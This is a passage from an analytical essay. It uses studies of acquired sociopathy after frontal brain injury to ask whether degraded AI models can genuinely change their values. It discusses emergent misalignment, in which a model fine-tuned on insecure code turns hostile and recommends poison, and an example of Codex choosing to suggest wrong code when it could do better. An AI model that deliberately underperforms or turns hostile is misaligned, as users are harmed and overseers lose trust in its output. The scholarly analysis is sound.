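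Miller and colleagues found two such networks. The larger group, of 47 lesions, was connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and neighbouring areas, which the researchers associate with poor inhibition. The other 14 lesions were connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Their network resembled that of lesions causing akinetic mutism, an extreme loss of the will to move or speak. Damage to some of the same circuits may therefore cause both aggression and apathy, even though they look like opposites. The case reports showed no clear difference in behaviour between the two groups. Where they gave enough detail to judge, most of the aggression was *reactive*, an impulsive response to provocation or frustration rather than a planned way to get something.

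Ryan Darby and colleagues had already applied the method to crime in 2018. They began with 17 people who had started to behave antisocially after brain lesions, and found that the lesions shared a network that overlapped mainly with regions involved in moral decisions, as *The origins of evil* reports. They also included 23 cases in which it was less clear that the damage came first, bringing the total to 40. The larger of Miller's two networks looks much like Darby's, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because 29 of Miller's 61 patients had also been in Darby's study. *The origins of evil* mapped the first 17 lesions with scans of people performing tasks and found that the maps for different lesions overlapped by no more than 29.4%, so the lesions may have less in common than a single "crime network" suggests.

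Even a perfect map would not tell us how often brain damage leads to crime. The rate for a given kind of lesion is

rate = patients with the lesion who offend ÷ all patients with the lesion.

Case reports can't establish how often brain damage leads to crime, because they include only some of the patients who offend and don't count the total number of patients. Almost half of Miller's 61 patients had committed a crime, but that figure is a poor guide to patients in general. Doctors rarely publish reports on stroke patients who commit no crimes, and 11 of the 61 were included because their crimes were violent. It can also be unclear whether the injury caused the crime. One man in de Oliveira-Souza's survey began stealing only some years after his injury, when his wife had left him and he had fallen into bad company.

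A few patients seem to have enjoyed other people's fear, which is hard to describe as an outburst. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues list a furrier, Franz Binz, who had been kind and fond of jokes until he fell from a high window. In hospital he took pleasure in frightening and tormenting other patients. KM, who damaged both frontal lobes at 16, became violent and liked to scare his neighbours by pretending to be in a rage. These cases look most like a new taste for cruelty, but they are rare, and the accounts are old and brief.

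KM developed severe epilepsy, and when he was 27 the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of his frontal lobes. KM had been violent, but after the operation he became considerate and popular, and his relatives said he was his "old self". Loring and Meador conclude that scarred, epileptic tissue can disturb behaviour more than its complete absence. KM's violence cannot have come only from lost inhibition, since he became gentler after losing more of his frontal lobes. Some of it must have come from activity in the damaged tissue.

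### How common is hostility?

Most people with frontal damage do not become violent. The Iowa researchers wrote in 1999 that the more than 25 patients they had studied with prefrontal damage acquired in adulthood generally did not steal or attack people or property. These patients could be impulsive and at risk of violating other people's rights, but they usually harmed themselves rather than others. When serious frontal injury does cause aggression, the aggression tends to be sporadic, set off by stress, and aimed at objects more often than at people, according to clinical work that Blair and Cipolotti cite.

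Personality change of some kind is much more common. *Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury* covers 1,027 people with head injuries in Shanghai. Psychiatrists diagnosed a personality disorder in 52.7% of those with damage to the frontal or temporal lobes, and in 11.0% of the rest. These were forensic cases, so the rates among all patients could well be lower. The diagnosis also includes far more than hostility.

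By comparison, de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues found only 85 adequately documented cases of acquired sociopathy in the literature up to April 2018. They left out Gage because of doubts about his injury and his story. Not all 85 were hostile. Seven entries mention little except blunted emotion, badly controlled reactions, poor decisions and lack of insight. That description is close to the Iowa syndrome but does not fit well with the survey's own definition of acquired sociopathy, a pervasive disregard for the rights of others.

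The survey also found that, among men, the damage was usually on the right or on both sides, whereas Barrash and colleagues found the strongest link to social disturbance on the left. One group of researchers chose patients by conduct and the other by lesion, and their disagreement is a reason not to trust any simple map of where damage changes character. Some people have extensive damage to both frontal lobes without any sociopathy, and a few people's personalities have improved after damage near the front of the brain.

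Hostility is therefore one part of the syndrome, and a small part for most patients. Apathy, poor planning and dulled feeling are more typical. One genuine case would still refute the exclusion claim, but frontal damage doesn't change everyone's character in the same way. Similar injuries leave one person listless, another reckless and a third aggressive, and the size and location of the lesion explain little of the difference. Earlier temperament and later circumstances presumably explain some of the rest, although JS had been a quiet man before his injury.

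### Damage in infancy

People injured very early in life have a worse outlook. In 1999 the Iowa researchers described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex had been injured before they were 16 months old. One, a 20-year-old woman, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months and seemed to recover within days. At three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole, lied constantly and attacked people, and when she had a baby she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The other, a 23-year-old man, had had a tumour removed at three months. He ran up debts, stole, threatened people and sometimes assaulted them, and like the woman he showed no guilt.

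Both patients had normal intelligence and had grown up in stable homes with educated parents. Their siblings were well adjusted, so upbringing is an unlikely explanation. Their aggression was impulsive, like that of most adult patients, and their lies and thefts were so childishly transparent that the researchers did not think the pair fitted the usual profile of a psychopath.

The two also knew less about right and wrong than patients injured as adults, who can usually explain the rules even if they don't follow them. When asked whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, the two reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, at a level typical of ten-year-olds. The researchers concluded that the early damage had stopped them from acquiring moral knowledge.

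This is more a suggestion than a finding, because it rests on only two patients. Evidence for the other half of the contrast, that adult patients have intact social knowledge, is also limited. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* points out that it comes from single cases or very small samples.

If the contrast holds, the argument from brain injury has to rely on people injured as adults. The woman hurt at 15 months had no settled values to lose, so her case cannot show that damage changes them. EVR and JS had behaved normally for decades before the damage. In this respect they resemble a chat model, which has already been trained to behave well before anyone fine-tunes it to write insecure code.

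## Do the patients' values change?

Gage's history doesn't show whether he cared less about other people or had only become worse at restraining himself. Relatives' ratings of later patients don't show this either, because the behaviour would look much the same in both cases.

Some researchers have tested what patients still know about good behaviour. Others have had patients choose between their own interests and someone else's, and worked out from those choices how much the patients valued the other person's interests.

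### What EVR still knew

In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether EVR, the accountant who ruined himself after his tumour operation, still knew how people ought to behave. They gave him social problems in the laboratory, such as finding ways to placate a spouse after breaking a flowerpot, or predicting what might happen if a bank teller handed over too much money. He did as well as healthy people or better. He also reasoned about moral dilemmas at least as maturely as most adults, unlike the two patients injured in infancy. In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio recalls that after listing plenty of good options, EVR said he still wouldn't know what to do.

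EVR's case is the best single piece of evidence that a patient can keep his social knowledge but lose the ability to use it. But his answers don't show how much he cared, since a competent fraudster could have given the same answers.

He was also only one patient, and he was shown the situations only as descriptions or cartoons. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, researchers asked 20 patients with ventromedial damage to interpret emotions that people expressed without words. These patients did worse than healthy volunteers, but nine patients with damage higher up and further out on the frontal lobes did not. So some patients may know the rules but miss the signs that a rule applies.

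### Gut feelings and the gambling task

Damasio explains patients like EVR with the *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" means bodily). When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, for instance with a faster heartbeat and sweating. Damasio proposes that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores the link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. When the person later considers a similar option, the region brings back a version of the state, or of the brain activity that goes with it. The option feels bad, and the person often drops it before thinking through the consequences. A patient without this region can still list the consequences, but no option feels worse than the others. That would explain why EVR could spend hours choosing a restaurant.

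Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game at which JS, the violent engineer, did well. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four packs. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty. Two packs pay $100 a card and cost $1,250 in penalties for every ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card and cost $250. Ten cards therefore bring

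high-paying pack: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250

low-paying pack: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250.

Nobody tells the players which packs are bad. Healthy players usually try all four and come to prefer the low-paying ones. They also start to sweat slightly more before they take a card from a bad pack, which Damasio's group interpreted as the somatic marker. Patients with ventromedial damage didn't show this warning response and kept choosing the bad packs. Some of them could eventually say which packs were bad but still chose from them.

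The most damaging criticism concerns the order of the cards. The bad packs carry few penalties at first, so players learn to prefer them and then have to unlearn that preference. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage played normally. The patients' trouble seems to have been with changing a preference once the rewards had changed. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* also lists this rival explanation. Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the role of unconscious feelings. They questioned healthy players more closely and found that most already knew which packs were better by the time they chose well, so these players did not need a bodily warning.

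Even if the somatic marker hypothesis is right, it doesn't settle whether EVR's values changed. A gut feeling might only be a signal of what a person already values, in which case EVR lost the signal but kept his values. But feeling bad at the thought of hurting a friend may be part of caring about the friend. If so, a patient who has lost the feeling cares less. The gambling task can't distinguish these possibilities, because only the player wins or loses.

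### How much is someone else's dollar worth?

In *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt*, Krajbich and colleagues (2009) measured concern for others by having six patients with ventromedial damage play several games in which another player could gain or lose money. In the dictator game, one player decides alone how to divide some money. In the trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to give back. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing.

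The researchers fitted the choices with a model in which people care about more than their own payoff. For a player who is ahead, the value of an outcome is

U = own payoff − b × (own payoff − other's payoff).

Here U is utility, a measure of how strongly the player favours the outcome. The difference in brackets is how far ahead the player is, and the *guilt weight* b measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. A similar penalty for envy, with its own weight, applies when the player is behind.

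Suppose a player can keep all of $10 or split it evenly. An even split is always worth 5, because nobody is ahead. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 10b. With a guilt weight of 0.6 that comes to 4, so the player shares. With a weight of 0.2 it comes to 8, and the player keeps the money. Rearranging the formula makes the meaning of b clearer:

U = (1 − b) × own payoff + b × other's payoff.

When the player is ahead, b is the weight the player gives to the other person's money. If b is zero, the player doesn't care how much the other person has, and if b is negative, the player would rather the other person had less.

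The patients gave away significantly less than the comparison group and were less trustworthy. In the model of their choices across all the games, they were unusually insensitive to guilt. They still had normal expectations about what other people would do, so they had not misunderstood the social situation. Noisier choices alone did not explain the difference either. *Choice noise* in such a model measures how randomly people depart from their own preferences, and a patient who had merely lost control might be expected to have more of it.

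"Guilt" is the researchers' name for a pattern in the choices, which could arise without any particular feeling. The pattern is what matters for value change, and a lower guilt weight is about as direct a measure of that change as anyone has found. However, it is evidence of indifference, which is very different from the malice of the patients who enjoyed frightening people. Nobody had measured these patients' guilt weights before their injuries, so the change is inferred from how other people played.

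Patients behave differently when someone else treats them unfairly. In the ultimatum game, a purely selfish player would accept an offer of $2 out of $10, because refusing can only lose them money. But Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with ventromedial damage refused unfair offers unusually often. They attributed the refusals to frustration that the patients could not control. If they are right, the injury weakened the patients' restraint in this game but may not have changed what they wanted.

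The patients are not generally suspicious of strangers. Healthy people risk less money when the outcome depends on a person than when it depends on a machine. In *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (2013), patients risked similar amounts in both cases, so they invested more in strangers than the comparison groups did. They seem to have lost the usual extra caution about people, which might partly explain EVR's disastrous business partnership.

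### Working for a stranger

In most of these games, every dollar the patient gives away is a dollar the patient loses, so a stingy split could come from caring less about the other person or from wanting money more. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, avoided this ambiguity by asking participants to give physical effort instead of money. They tested 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people, which is a large study for such a rare injury.

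On each trial, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle for between two and ten. The squeeze took 30% to 70% of their own maximum grip. In half the trials the credits became money for them, and in the other half for an anonymous stranger. They had seen only the stranger's gloved hand, waving from behind a door. (The stranger was really a member of the research team, but no participant reported doubting that the choices affected someone else.)

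The patients worked for their own money about as willingly as anyone else. When the stranger stood to gain, their odds of choosing to work were about a third of the healthy group's and a quarter of those of patients with damage elsewhere. Lockwood and colleagues then fitted the choices with a model in which effort reduces the value of a reward:

value = reward − K × effort².

A larger K means effort puts the person off more. Patients with ventromedial damage had almost the same K as patients with damage elsewhere when working for themselves, but their K was about 2.2 times as high as that of the other patients when working for the stranger. The groups did not differ significantly in how consistently they chose.

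Even after agreeing to help the stranger, the patients squeezed hard enough in only 87% of trials, compared with 95% when they were working for themselves. Healthy people managed about 97% in both cases. Lockwood and colleagues call the patients' pattern "superficial prosociality". The patients could evidently squeeze hard enough when the money was theirs, so weakness of will doesn't seem to explain the difference.

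This is the strongest evidence that ventromedial damage changes what people care about. A general loss of self-control or energy should have affected both kinds of trial. Misread faces and provocation can't explain the result either, because the patients saw no face and the stranger had done nothing to provoke them. Every patient's brain damage was at least two years old, so the result is unlikely to reflect a temporary phase of recovery.

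The average combines patients whose behaviour differed with the location of their damage. Patients with damage to the inner surface of the region tended to work less for the stranger and more for themselves. Those with damage slightly further out tended to show the opposite pattern, relative to other patients in the ventromedial group. Injury to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can therefore shift behaviour in either direction, which may be one reason why some patients become callous and others don't.

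In a later study from the same laboratory, *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), 28 patients chose repeatedly between two symbols. One symbol won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. The points went to the patient, to a stranger or to nobody. When the points went to a stranger, the patients picked the better symbol only 57% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. They did better when the points went to nobody, so they could learn the task.

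The patients had also lost the advantage that healthy people show when they play for themselves, and were no more accurate when they won money than when nobody did. This seems to fit EVR, who damaged his own interests at least as badly as his family's, better than it fits a simple turn towards selfishness. However, the study doesn't independently confirm Lockwood's, because both groups of patients came from the same database of 453 people and many individuals probably took part in both.

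A more recent experiment, reported in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It tested whether such patients avoid thinking about other people's feelings. Before each of 40 photographs of refugee children, participants chose whether to focus on what the child felt or to describe the child's appearance. The 13 patients with ventromedial damage chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with other damage and 37% for healthy people. The researchers had predicted that the ventromedial group would choose feelings less often than the others. A second test, in which participants imagined how another person would react to a picture, showed no difference either.

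The result counts against the idea that these patients have no interest in other people. It conflicts less with Lockwood's finding, because being willing to think about a child's feelings is different from being willing to do something for the child. The study was also too small to detect any but a fairly large difference. Scheffer and colleagues add that such patients are known for performing well in structured tests and badly in everyday life. They cite an experiment in which participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then divided money with that person. Healthy people gave more to a partner they believed was suffering, but patients with ventromedial damage did not.

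### Inconsistent preferences

Patients with ventromedial damage are less consistent in their preferences than other people, which we wouldn't expect if they simply had new values. In a 2007 study, Fellows and Farah showed people pairs of foods, famous people or colours and asked which they preferred. The choices carried no risk and didn't affect anyone else. Someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums should prefer apples to plums. Patients with ventromedial damage broke this rule more often than healthy people or patients with frontal damage elsewhere did.

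According to NEJM Clinician, Fellows proposed in a review the same year that the region encodes the current value of each option relative to the others. Damage to it would make the comparison unreliable, so a patient might like apples best and still fail to choose them. On this view, the patient's values could be much the same as before but guide his choices less reliably.

The same kind of injury makes people inconsistent about fruit but not about money, possibly because Lockwood's participants saw the reward and the effort displayed on a screen, while Fellows and Farah's had to work out how much they liked each thing. Gueguen's experiment doesn't settle the matter, because although choice noise did not differ significantly between the patients and either comparison group, the data were too weak to show that it was the same.

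Noise in a patient's choices can also look like a change of values. If healthy people nearly always choose to share, a patient who chooses more randomly will share less often without caring any less. But noise can't easily explain why Lockwood's patients became less helpful to a stranger while staying just as willing to work for themselves. Some patients probably both care less about others and choose less consistently with their own preferences.

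### Moral dilemmas

Besides the economic games, which measure what patients do, separate experiments have tested what patients judge to be right. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 imaginary scenarios to six patients with ventromedial damage on both sides, 12 with other brain damage and 12 healthy people. A utilitarian judgement favours whatever produces the most welfare overall, such as killing one person to save five.

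The patients answered normally when the scenario had no moral content or the harm was indirect, as when someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. They answered differently when the harm was direct, as when someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop the boxcar. In the hardest of these cases, the odds that a patient would approve were 4.7 times the healthy group's and 5.4 times those of patients with other brain damage. The patients approved more often in all 13 hard cases, including one about smothering one's own baby to save a number of people.

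Eight other scenarios were just as emotional but offered no great benefit to others. One was about abandoning a baby to escape the burden of caring for it. Every patient rejected all eight. Koenigs and colleagues conclude that the patients still knew explicit rules against harm and in favour of saving lives, but lacked the emotional reaction that normally counts against the harm when those rules conflict.

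Other researchers have repeatedly found the same shift, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018). Patients with ventromedial damage also tend to judge an act by its result and overlook the intention behind it, so a failed attempt to hurt someone may seem less bad to them. Not all brain damage causes the shift. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, approved of sacrificing one person less often than healthy people did. The patients' skin responses also showed more emotional arousal during the task.

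The ventromedial patients approved of harming one person only when it would save others, so this evidence doesn't show that they are more callous. Their judgements do suggest that the horror of hurting someone with their own hands now influences them less. But they may not act on those judgements. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) points out that nobody gained or lost anything in the dilemmas, whereas the players in the ultimatum game made real decisions about money. It also questions whether a simple change in emotional responsiveness can explain both results, because the patients seem too unemotional in one and too emotional in the other. Koenigs and colleagues answer that the injury both weakens concern for others and leaves patients poorly able to control their anger when someone provokes them directly.

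### Belief without motivation

Philosophers have used the same patients to test *motivational internalism*, the view that moral judgements by their nature motivate the people who make them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation* describes a strong version, on which anyone who judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it, even if she acts from self-interest instead. A person who sincerely believed that stealing was wrong but was not motivated at all by that belief would be a counterexample.

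Adina Roskies argues in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003) that acquired sociopaths make moral judgments without being motivated by them, which contradicts the internalist claim that moral judgments necessarily motivate. Internalists can avoid the counterexample by weakening their claim, but she thinks it then becomes too weak to be interesting. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), she compares the patients with people whose hippocampus is damaged, who struggle to form new memories but keep many old ones. Nobody doubts that these people believe what they remember. Similarly, she suggests, people need the ventromedial region to acquire moral concepts but can keep them without it. On her account, the injury cuts the pathway from moral beliefs to emotion and action but leaves the beliefs in place.

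Michael Cholbi doubts that the patients have the moral beliefs, because someone can reason well about what would follow *if* slavery were wrong without believing that it is. Roskies replies that this can't explain how patients answer a direct question. Saying whether it is wrong to sell human beings requires a view on whether slavery is wrong, which conditional reasoning alone can't provide.

Cholbi also argues that people who believe something typically behave as though they do, and these patients don't. Roskies thinks this argument may be circular. If "typically" allows no exceptions, Cholbi has only restated internalism. If it allows exceptions, the patients may be among them.

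In his most unusual argument, Cholbi suggests that patients with ventromedial damage are unreliable when they report their own beliefs, because they have difficulty interpreting other people's minds. Roskies answers that these patients pass the standard tests of whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. They fail at recognising social blunders, which also requires a sense of how a blunder would make someone feel. She sees no reason why this problem with emotion should stop patients from knowing what they believe.

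Roskies has the better of this exchange, but the experiments on dilemmas complicate her case. She relies on the patients' giving the same answers to moral questions as everyone else. They do so for easy questions, and Koenigs and colleagues later showed that they don't for some hard ones. Some of their moral judgements seem to have changed along with their motivation. Lockwood's results raise a different difficulty, because her patients were *less* motivated to help a stranger, not wholly unmotivated. Strong internalism requires only some motivation, so it could survive a partial loss. (Nobody asked the patients whether they thought they ought to help, so the experiment is not a direct test.)

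Roskies lists several ways in which Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine defend internalism. One is that the patients use moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense, calling an act wrong to mean that other people call it wrong. Another is that the patients are motivated after all. The dispute continued in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017). Its abstract notes that the patients make poor decisions in many parts of their lives, so whatever they have lost is not confined to morality.

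If Roskies is right, patients may sincerely hold the moral beliefs they always held. Their values would still have changed, because value change concerns choices, and a patient who is no longer moved by other people's interests will make different choices in a lasting, patterned way. Someone who identifies a person's values with moral beliefs would disagree. The change is even deeper if Cholbi's defence of internalism is right, or if the patients only report what others call wrong, because they have then lost the moral beliefs too.

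The patients' values are unchanged only if they still want to treat people well as much as they did before, and something stops them. This may be true of the man who touched women, knew it was wrong and said he could not resist. It is harder to believe of Lockwood's patients, who squeezed the handle hard enough when the money was for themselves. Their injury might block only the motives that concern other people, but this is hard to distinguish from weakening those motives, since a few seconds' effort so often put the patients off when a stranger would benefit and not when they would benefit themselves.

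## Can one change be both damage and new values?

Someone who holds the exclusion claim can accept that Lockwood's patients were unusually unwilling to work for a stranger and still deny that their values changed. They would argue that the difference is a symptom, not a value, because a lesion caused it. Experiments can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what "damage" and "values" mean.

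Calling a change *damage* describes how it came about and what the system lost, while calling it a *value change* describes what the agent's choices favour afterwards. Neither description determines the other, so there are four combinations: a change can be both, only damage, only a value change, or neither.

| | Values unchanged | Values changed |
|---|---|---|
| **No damage** | Someone to whom nothing has happened | Someone persuaded to adopt new ideals |
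| **Damage** | A patient with aphasia | A patient with acquired sociopathy |

A stroke can leave a woman unable to find the word for water without changing what she wants. Language models whose output became vague after researchers damaged their components may be in the same position. Persuasion can change a person's priorities without impairing memory, speech or reasoning, as when a man reads about factory farming and gives up meat.

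If the exclusion claim is right, nobody belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. The claim is about hostility that comes *from* degradation, so to refute it we need a person whose injury produced his new values. A man who has a stroke and finds religion years later for unrelated reasons doesn't count. In acquired sociopathy, the injury may change values very directly. Suppose other people's welfare used to influence a patient because his ventromedial prefrontal cortex gave it some weight. Then losing that region and caring less are the same event.

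### Two accounts of dysfunction

Philosophers of medicine have long argued about what makes a condition a disease, and most of what they say applies to injuries too. The two accounts that matter most here, by Christopher Boorse and Jerome Wakefield, both start from the idea that some part of the body or mind has stopped performing its function, but they differ over what determines that function.

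Boorse defines the function of an organism's part as what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, he holds that a person has a disease when a part's efficiency falls more than a certain amount below the average for comparable people. Boorse admits that the exact amount is a convention, but he thinks the rest is biological fact. He treats whether the condition is bad for the person as a separate question, and uses the word "illness" only for conditions that are bad for the person.

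Wakefield also requires that a mechanism fail at what natural selection designed it to do, and that the failure harm the person. Boorse (2024) still rejects the harm requirement, pointing out that medicine recognises many chronic diseases that cause no noticeable symptoms for most of their course, and many skin conditions that are typically harmless.

Each account has well-known problems. Tooth decay is so common that it is statistically normal, so Boorse has trouble counting it as a disease. Wakefield has to show that natural selection shaped the mechanism, which is difficult, and a part that arose as a by-product can't malfunction in his sense.

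EVR, the accountant who ruined himself after his operation, probably had a dysfunction on either account. In most adults the ventromedial region helps with decisions about work, money and other people, and his no longer did. Wakefield would also need evidence that natural selection shaped the region for this purpose, which is plausible but hard to prove. The harm his account requires is obvious. Both diagnoses depend on what a region of EVR's brain had stopped doing, not on what he wanted afterwards, so neither rules out that he wanted something new.

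Wakefield's requirement of harm fits JS, the violent engineer, less well, because JS mostly harmed other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who call a condition a disease may mean that it is bad for the person who has it or bad for everyone else, and that they sometimes present the second judgement as the first. The two would be easy to confuse when a patient is hostile but content with himself.

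### What is a network's function?

Neither account applies directly to a neural network, which belongs to no species and did not evolve by natural selection. The obvious substitute is to define a network's function as whatever its makers want it to do. Some classifications of AI risk come close to this definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides malfunctions into misalignment, in which a system's goals deviate from what people intended, and "pure malfunction", in which it stops working as intended for any other reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, also lists loss of control under malfunctions, along with fabricated information and flawed code.

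If "function" has this meaning, every misaligned model is malfunctioning, and the exclusion claim is false by definition. Refuting the claim this way teaches us nothing about patients or models, so the argument from brain injury has to use the narrower sense of damage, the loss or disorder of an ability.

The opposite wording makes the exclusion claim true by definition. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) sort harmful actions by AI agents into three classes that can't overlap. An action is misuse if the situation is malicious or someone has deliberately compromised the agent. In a harmless situation, it is a malfunction if the agent is unreliable, and misalignment only if the agent is "functionally reliable". The scheme is sensible for their purpose, because they wanted clean boundaries so that they could test 21 agents for harmful choices that came from the agents' own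 reasoning.

It is much less useful for deciding what is wrong with the insecure-code model. Chen and colleagues classify emergent misalignment as misuse because fine-tuning caused it. Their scheme also allows no degrees of reliability. A model that has become slightly worse at arithmetic and now recommends poison must be classed as either reliable or unreliable, and that choice determines whether its advice counts as misaligned.

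An older definition of misalignment is less demanding. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced an early model for writing programs called Codex, informally calls a system misaligned if it is "capable" of a task that people want done but "chooses" not to do it. For example, when a user's code contained subtle mistakes, Codex sometimes suggested code that looked good but was wrong, even though it could do better. A misaligned system in this sense must still be able to do the task in question, but it may have lost any number of other abilities. By this definition, Lockwood's patients were misaligned even though they had brain damage, because they were able to help the stranger and often didn't.

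In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) say that a device *dysfunctions* when it does its job less reliably or less well than people can reasonably expect of its type. It *misfunctions* when it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect. One of their examples is a camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer.

Floridi and colleagues reject the idea that a camera's function is to take pictures *without burning anyone*, which would mean that the hot camera is failing at its job. They reply that the function would then also have to include not smelling, smoking, whining or interfering with the radio, and the list has no end. They treat such demands as limits on how a device should do its job. The same reply works against including "never be hostile" in the function of a chatbot. Developers do want that, but if every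 such wish is part of the function, we return to the definition that made the argument trivial.

The most useful example from Floridi and colleagues is a water heater that leaks carbon monoxide. The heater as a whole misfunctions, because it still heats water but also leaks gas. The usual cause is a failed seal, and the seal dysfunctions, because it no longer keeps the gas in, which is its only job. A person looking at the heater and a person looking at the seal can give different diagnoses and both be right. Floridi and colleagues also describe a gas oven that scorched the floor, not because any part had failed but because the manufacturer never fitted a proper heat shield. The two patients injured in infancy are more like the oven, since they never acquired the moral knowledge they lacked, while EVR and JS are more like the heater.

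Floridi and colleagues think software itself cannot dysfunction, because they trace all its failures to errors in design. De Haas and Houkes (2025) reply in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that such arguments depend on questionable assumptions about software and its makers, including one they call "complete control". Even if Floridi and colleagues are right about ordinary programs, engineers don't write a network's weights by hand, so it would be strange to blame a design error every time further training destroys one of the network's abilities.

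We could also try to adapt Wakefield's account by putting training in the place of natural selection, so that a network's function would be whatever training selected it to do. But such functions change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares language models with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once children started playing with it. The paper argues that training after the first stage similarly makes a language model more than a predictor of the next word. On this account, fine-tuning on insecure code gives the model a new function, and the model is working properly when it writes insecure code. Its hostility on other subjects was never a target of the training, so it looks like a by-product, and Wakefield's theory barely addresses by-products.

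Boorse's account does slightly better if we compare the fine-tuned model with the original rather than with other models trained the same way. As Floridi and colleagues remark, a broken dart gun is still broken even if it shoots as well as other broken dart guns. The philosopher Robert Cummins's account is probably the best fit. It defines a part's function as what the part contributes to the working of the whole system, however it came to be there. Researchers can list what a model could do before fine-tuning, find out which parts made this possible, and check whether those parts still do so. Somebody has to choose which abilities to list, but they can choose before they know whether they will like the result.

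Kindness has to stay off the list of abilities. If it counts as one, every change for the worse is a loss of ability and the argument is trivial again. The abilities that matter are those a person could use for good or bad ends, such as predicting that a remark will make someone angry or comparing two options consistently. A rough test of whether an ability remains is whether the system can still use it when given another reason to. A patient who recognises anger in a face when paid to, but otherwise ignores it, has kept the ability and changed in some other way.

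This test is not essential for the patients, because surgery or a scan can confirm the injury independently. A fine-tuned network has no dead tissue, so the case for calling it damaged has to rest on what it can no longer do.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that language models have no goals, intentions or values, and that what we call misalignment is a mismatch between a training procedure and the behaviour its designers specified. If so, a network has no values to change, which would be a reason to reject the comparison with brain injury. The definition of value change used here avoids part of this dispute because it refers only to a pattern in choices, though someone could still deny that a model's outputs are choices. That denial doesn't support the exclusion claim, because it would apply equally to a hostile model that was working perfectly.

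### Less guilt or more noise?

A small calculation shows how disorder and new values differ in their effects on behaviour, and how easily we can mistake one for the other. Consider again a player who can keep 10 units or split them evenly with someone else. If the player's guilt weight is b, the advantage of keeping everything is

d = (10 − 10b) − 5 = 5 − 10b.

A player whose guilt weight is above 0.5 prefers to share, and one whose guilt weight is below 0.5 prefers to keep the money.

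People don't always choose what they prefer. Researchers often allow for this with a logistic rule:

P(keep all) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/t)),

where t is the choice noise. When t is small, even a slight preference decides nearly every choice. As t grows, d/t shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches one half, whatever the player prefers.

Take a player with a guilt weight of 0.6 and noise of 0.5. Then d is −1 and d/t is −2, so the player keeps everything about 12% of the time. The table shows what happens when an injury raises the noise, lowers the guilt weight, or does both. (The numbers are invented.)

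| Player | Guilt weight b | Choice noise t | Keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the injury | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| More noise | 0.6 | 5 | 45% |
| Less guilt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 98% |
| Both | 0.3 | 5 | 60% |

With more noise, a player who nearly always shared the money chooses almost at random. No amount of noise will make him keep it more than half the time, because noise weakens the influence of his preference without reversing it. With less guilt instead, he keeps the money about as consistently as he used to share it.

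The player in the last row is a counterexample to the exclusion claim. His choices are disordered, yet he keeps the money more than half the time, which noise alone could not cause. The noise does hide how far his values have moved, because a researcher who wrongly assumed that it was still 0.5 would calculate a guilt weight of 0.48 and conclude that he now only slightly preferred keeping the money to sharing it.

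A single percentage isn't enough to tell the two causes apart. A player with the original low noise and a guilt weight of 0.51 also keeps the money 45% of the time, like the noisy player. If sharing gives each person 6 units instead of 5, the noisy player's rate falls only to 40%, while the other player's falls to 10%. This is one reason experimenters vary the rewards from trial to trial.

The model also has no term for a player's history. If a cynical friend talked one healthy player down from 0.6 to 0.3, and a lesion had the same effect on another, the two would behave identically. To find out which of them had the injury, a researcher would have to look at their brains or test abilities that the game doesn't use.

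### When disorder has a direction

The logistic rule assumes that confused choices fall evenly on both options, but often they don't. When JS failed the sentence test, for example, he said the word that the sentence had primed him to say rather than a random one.

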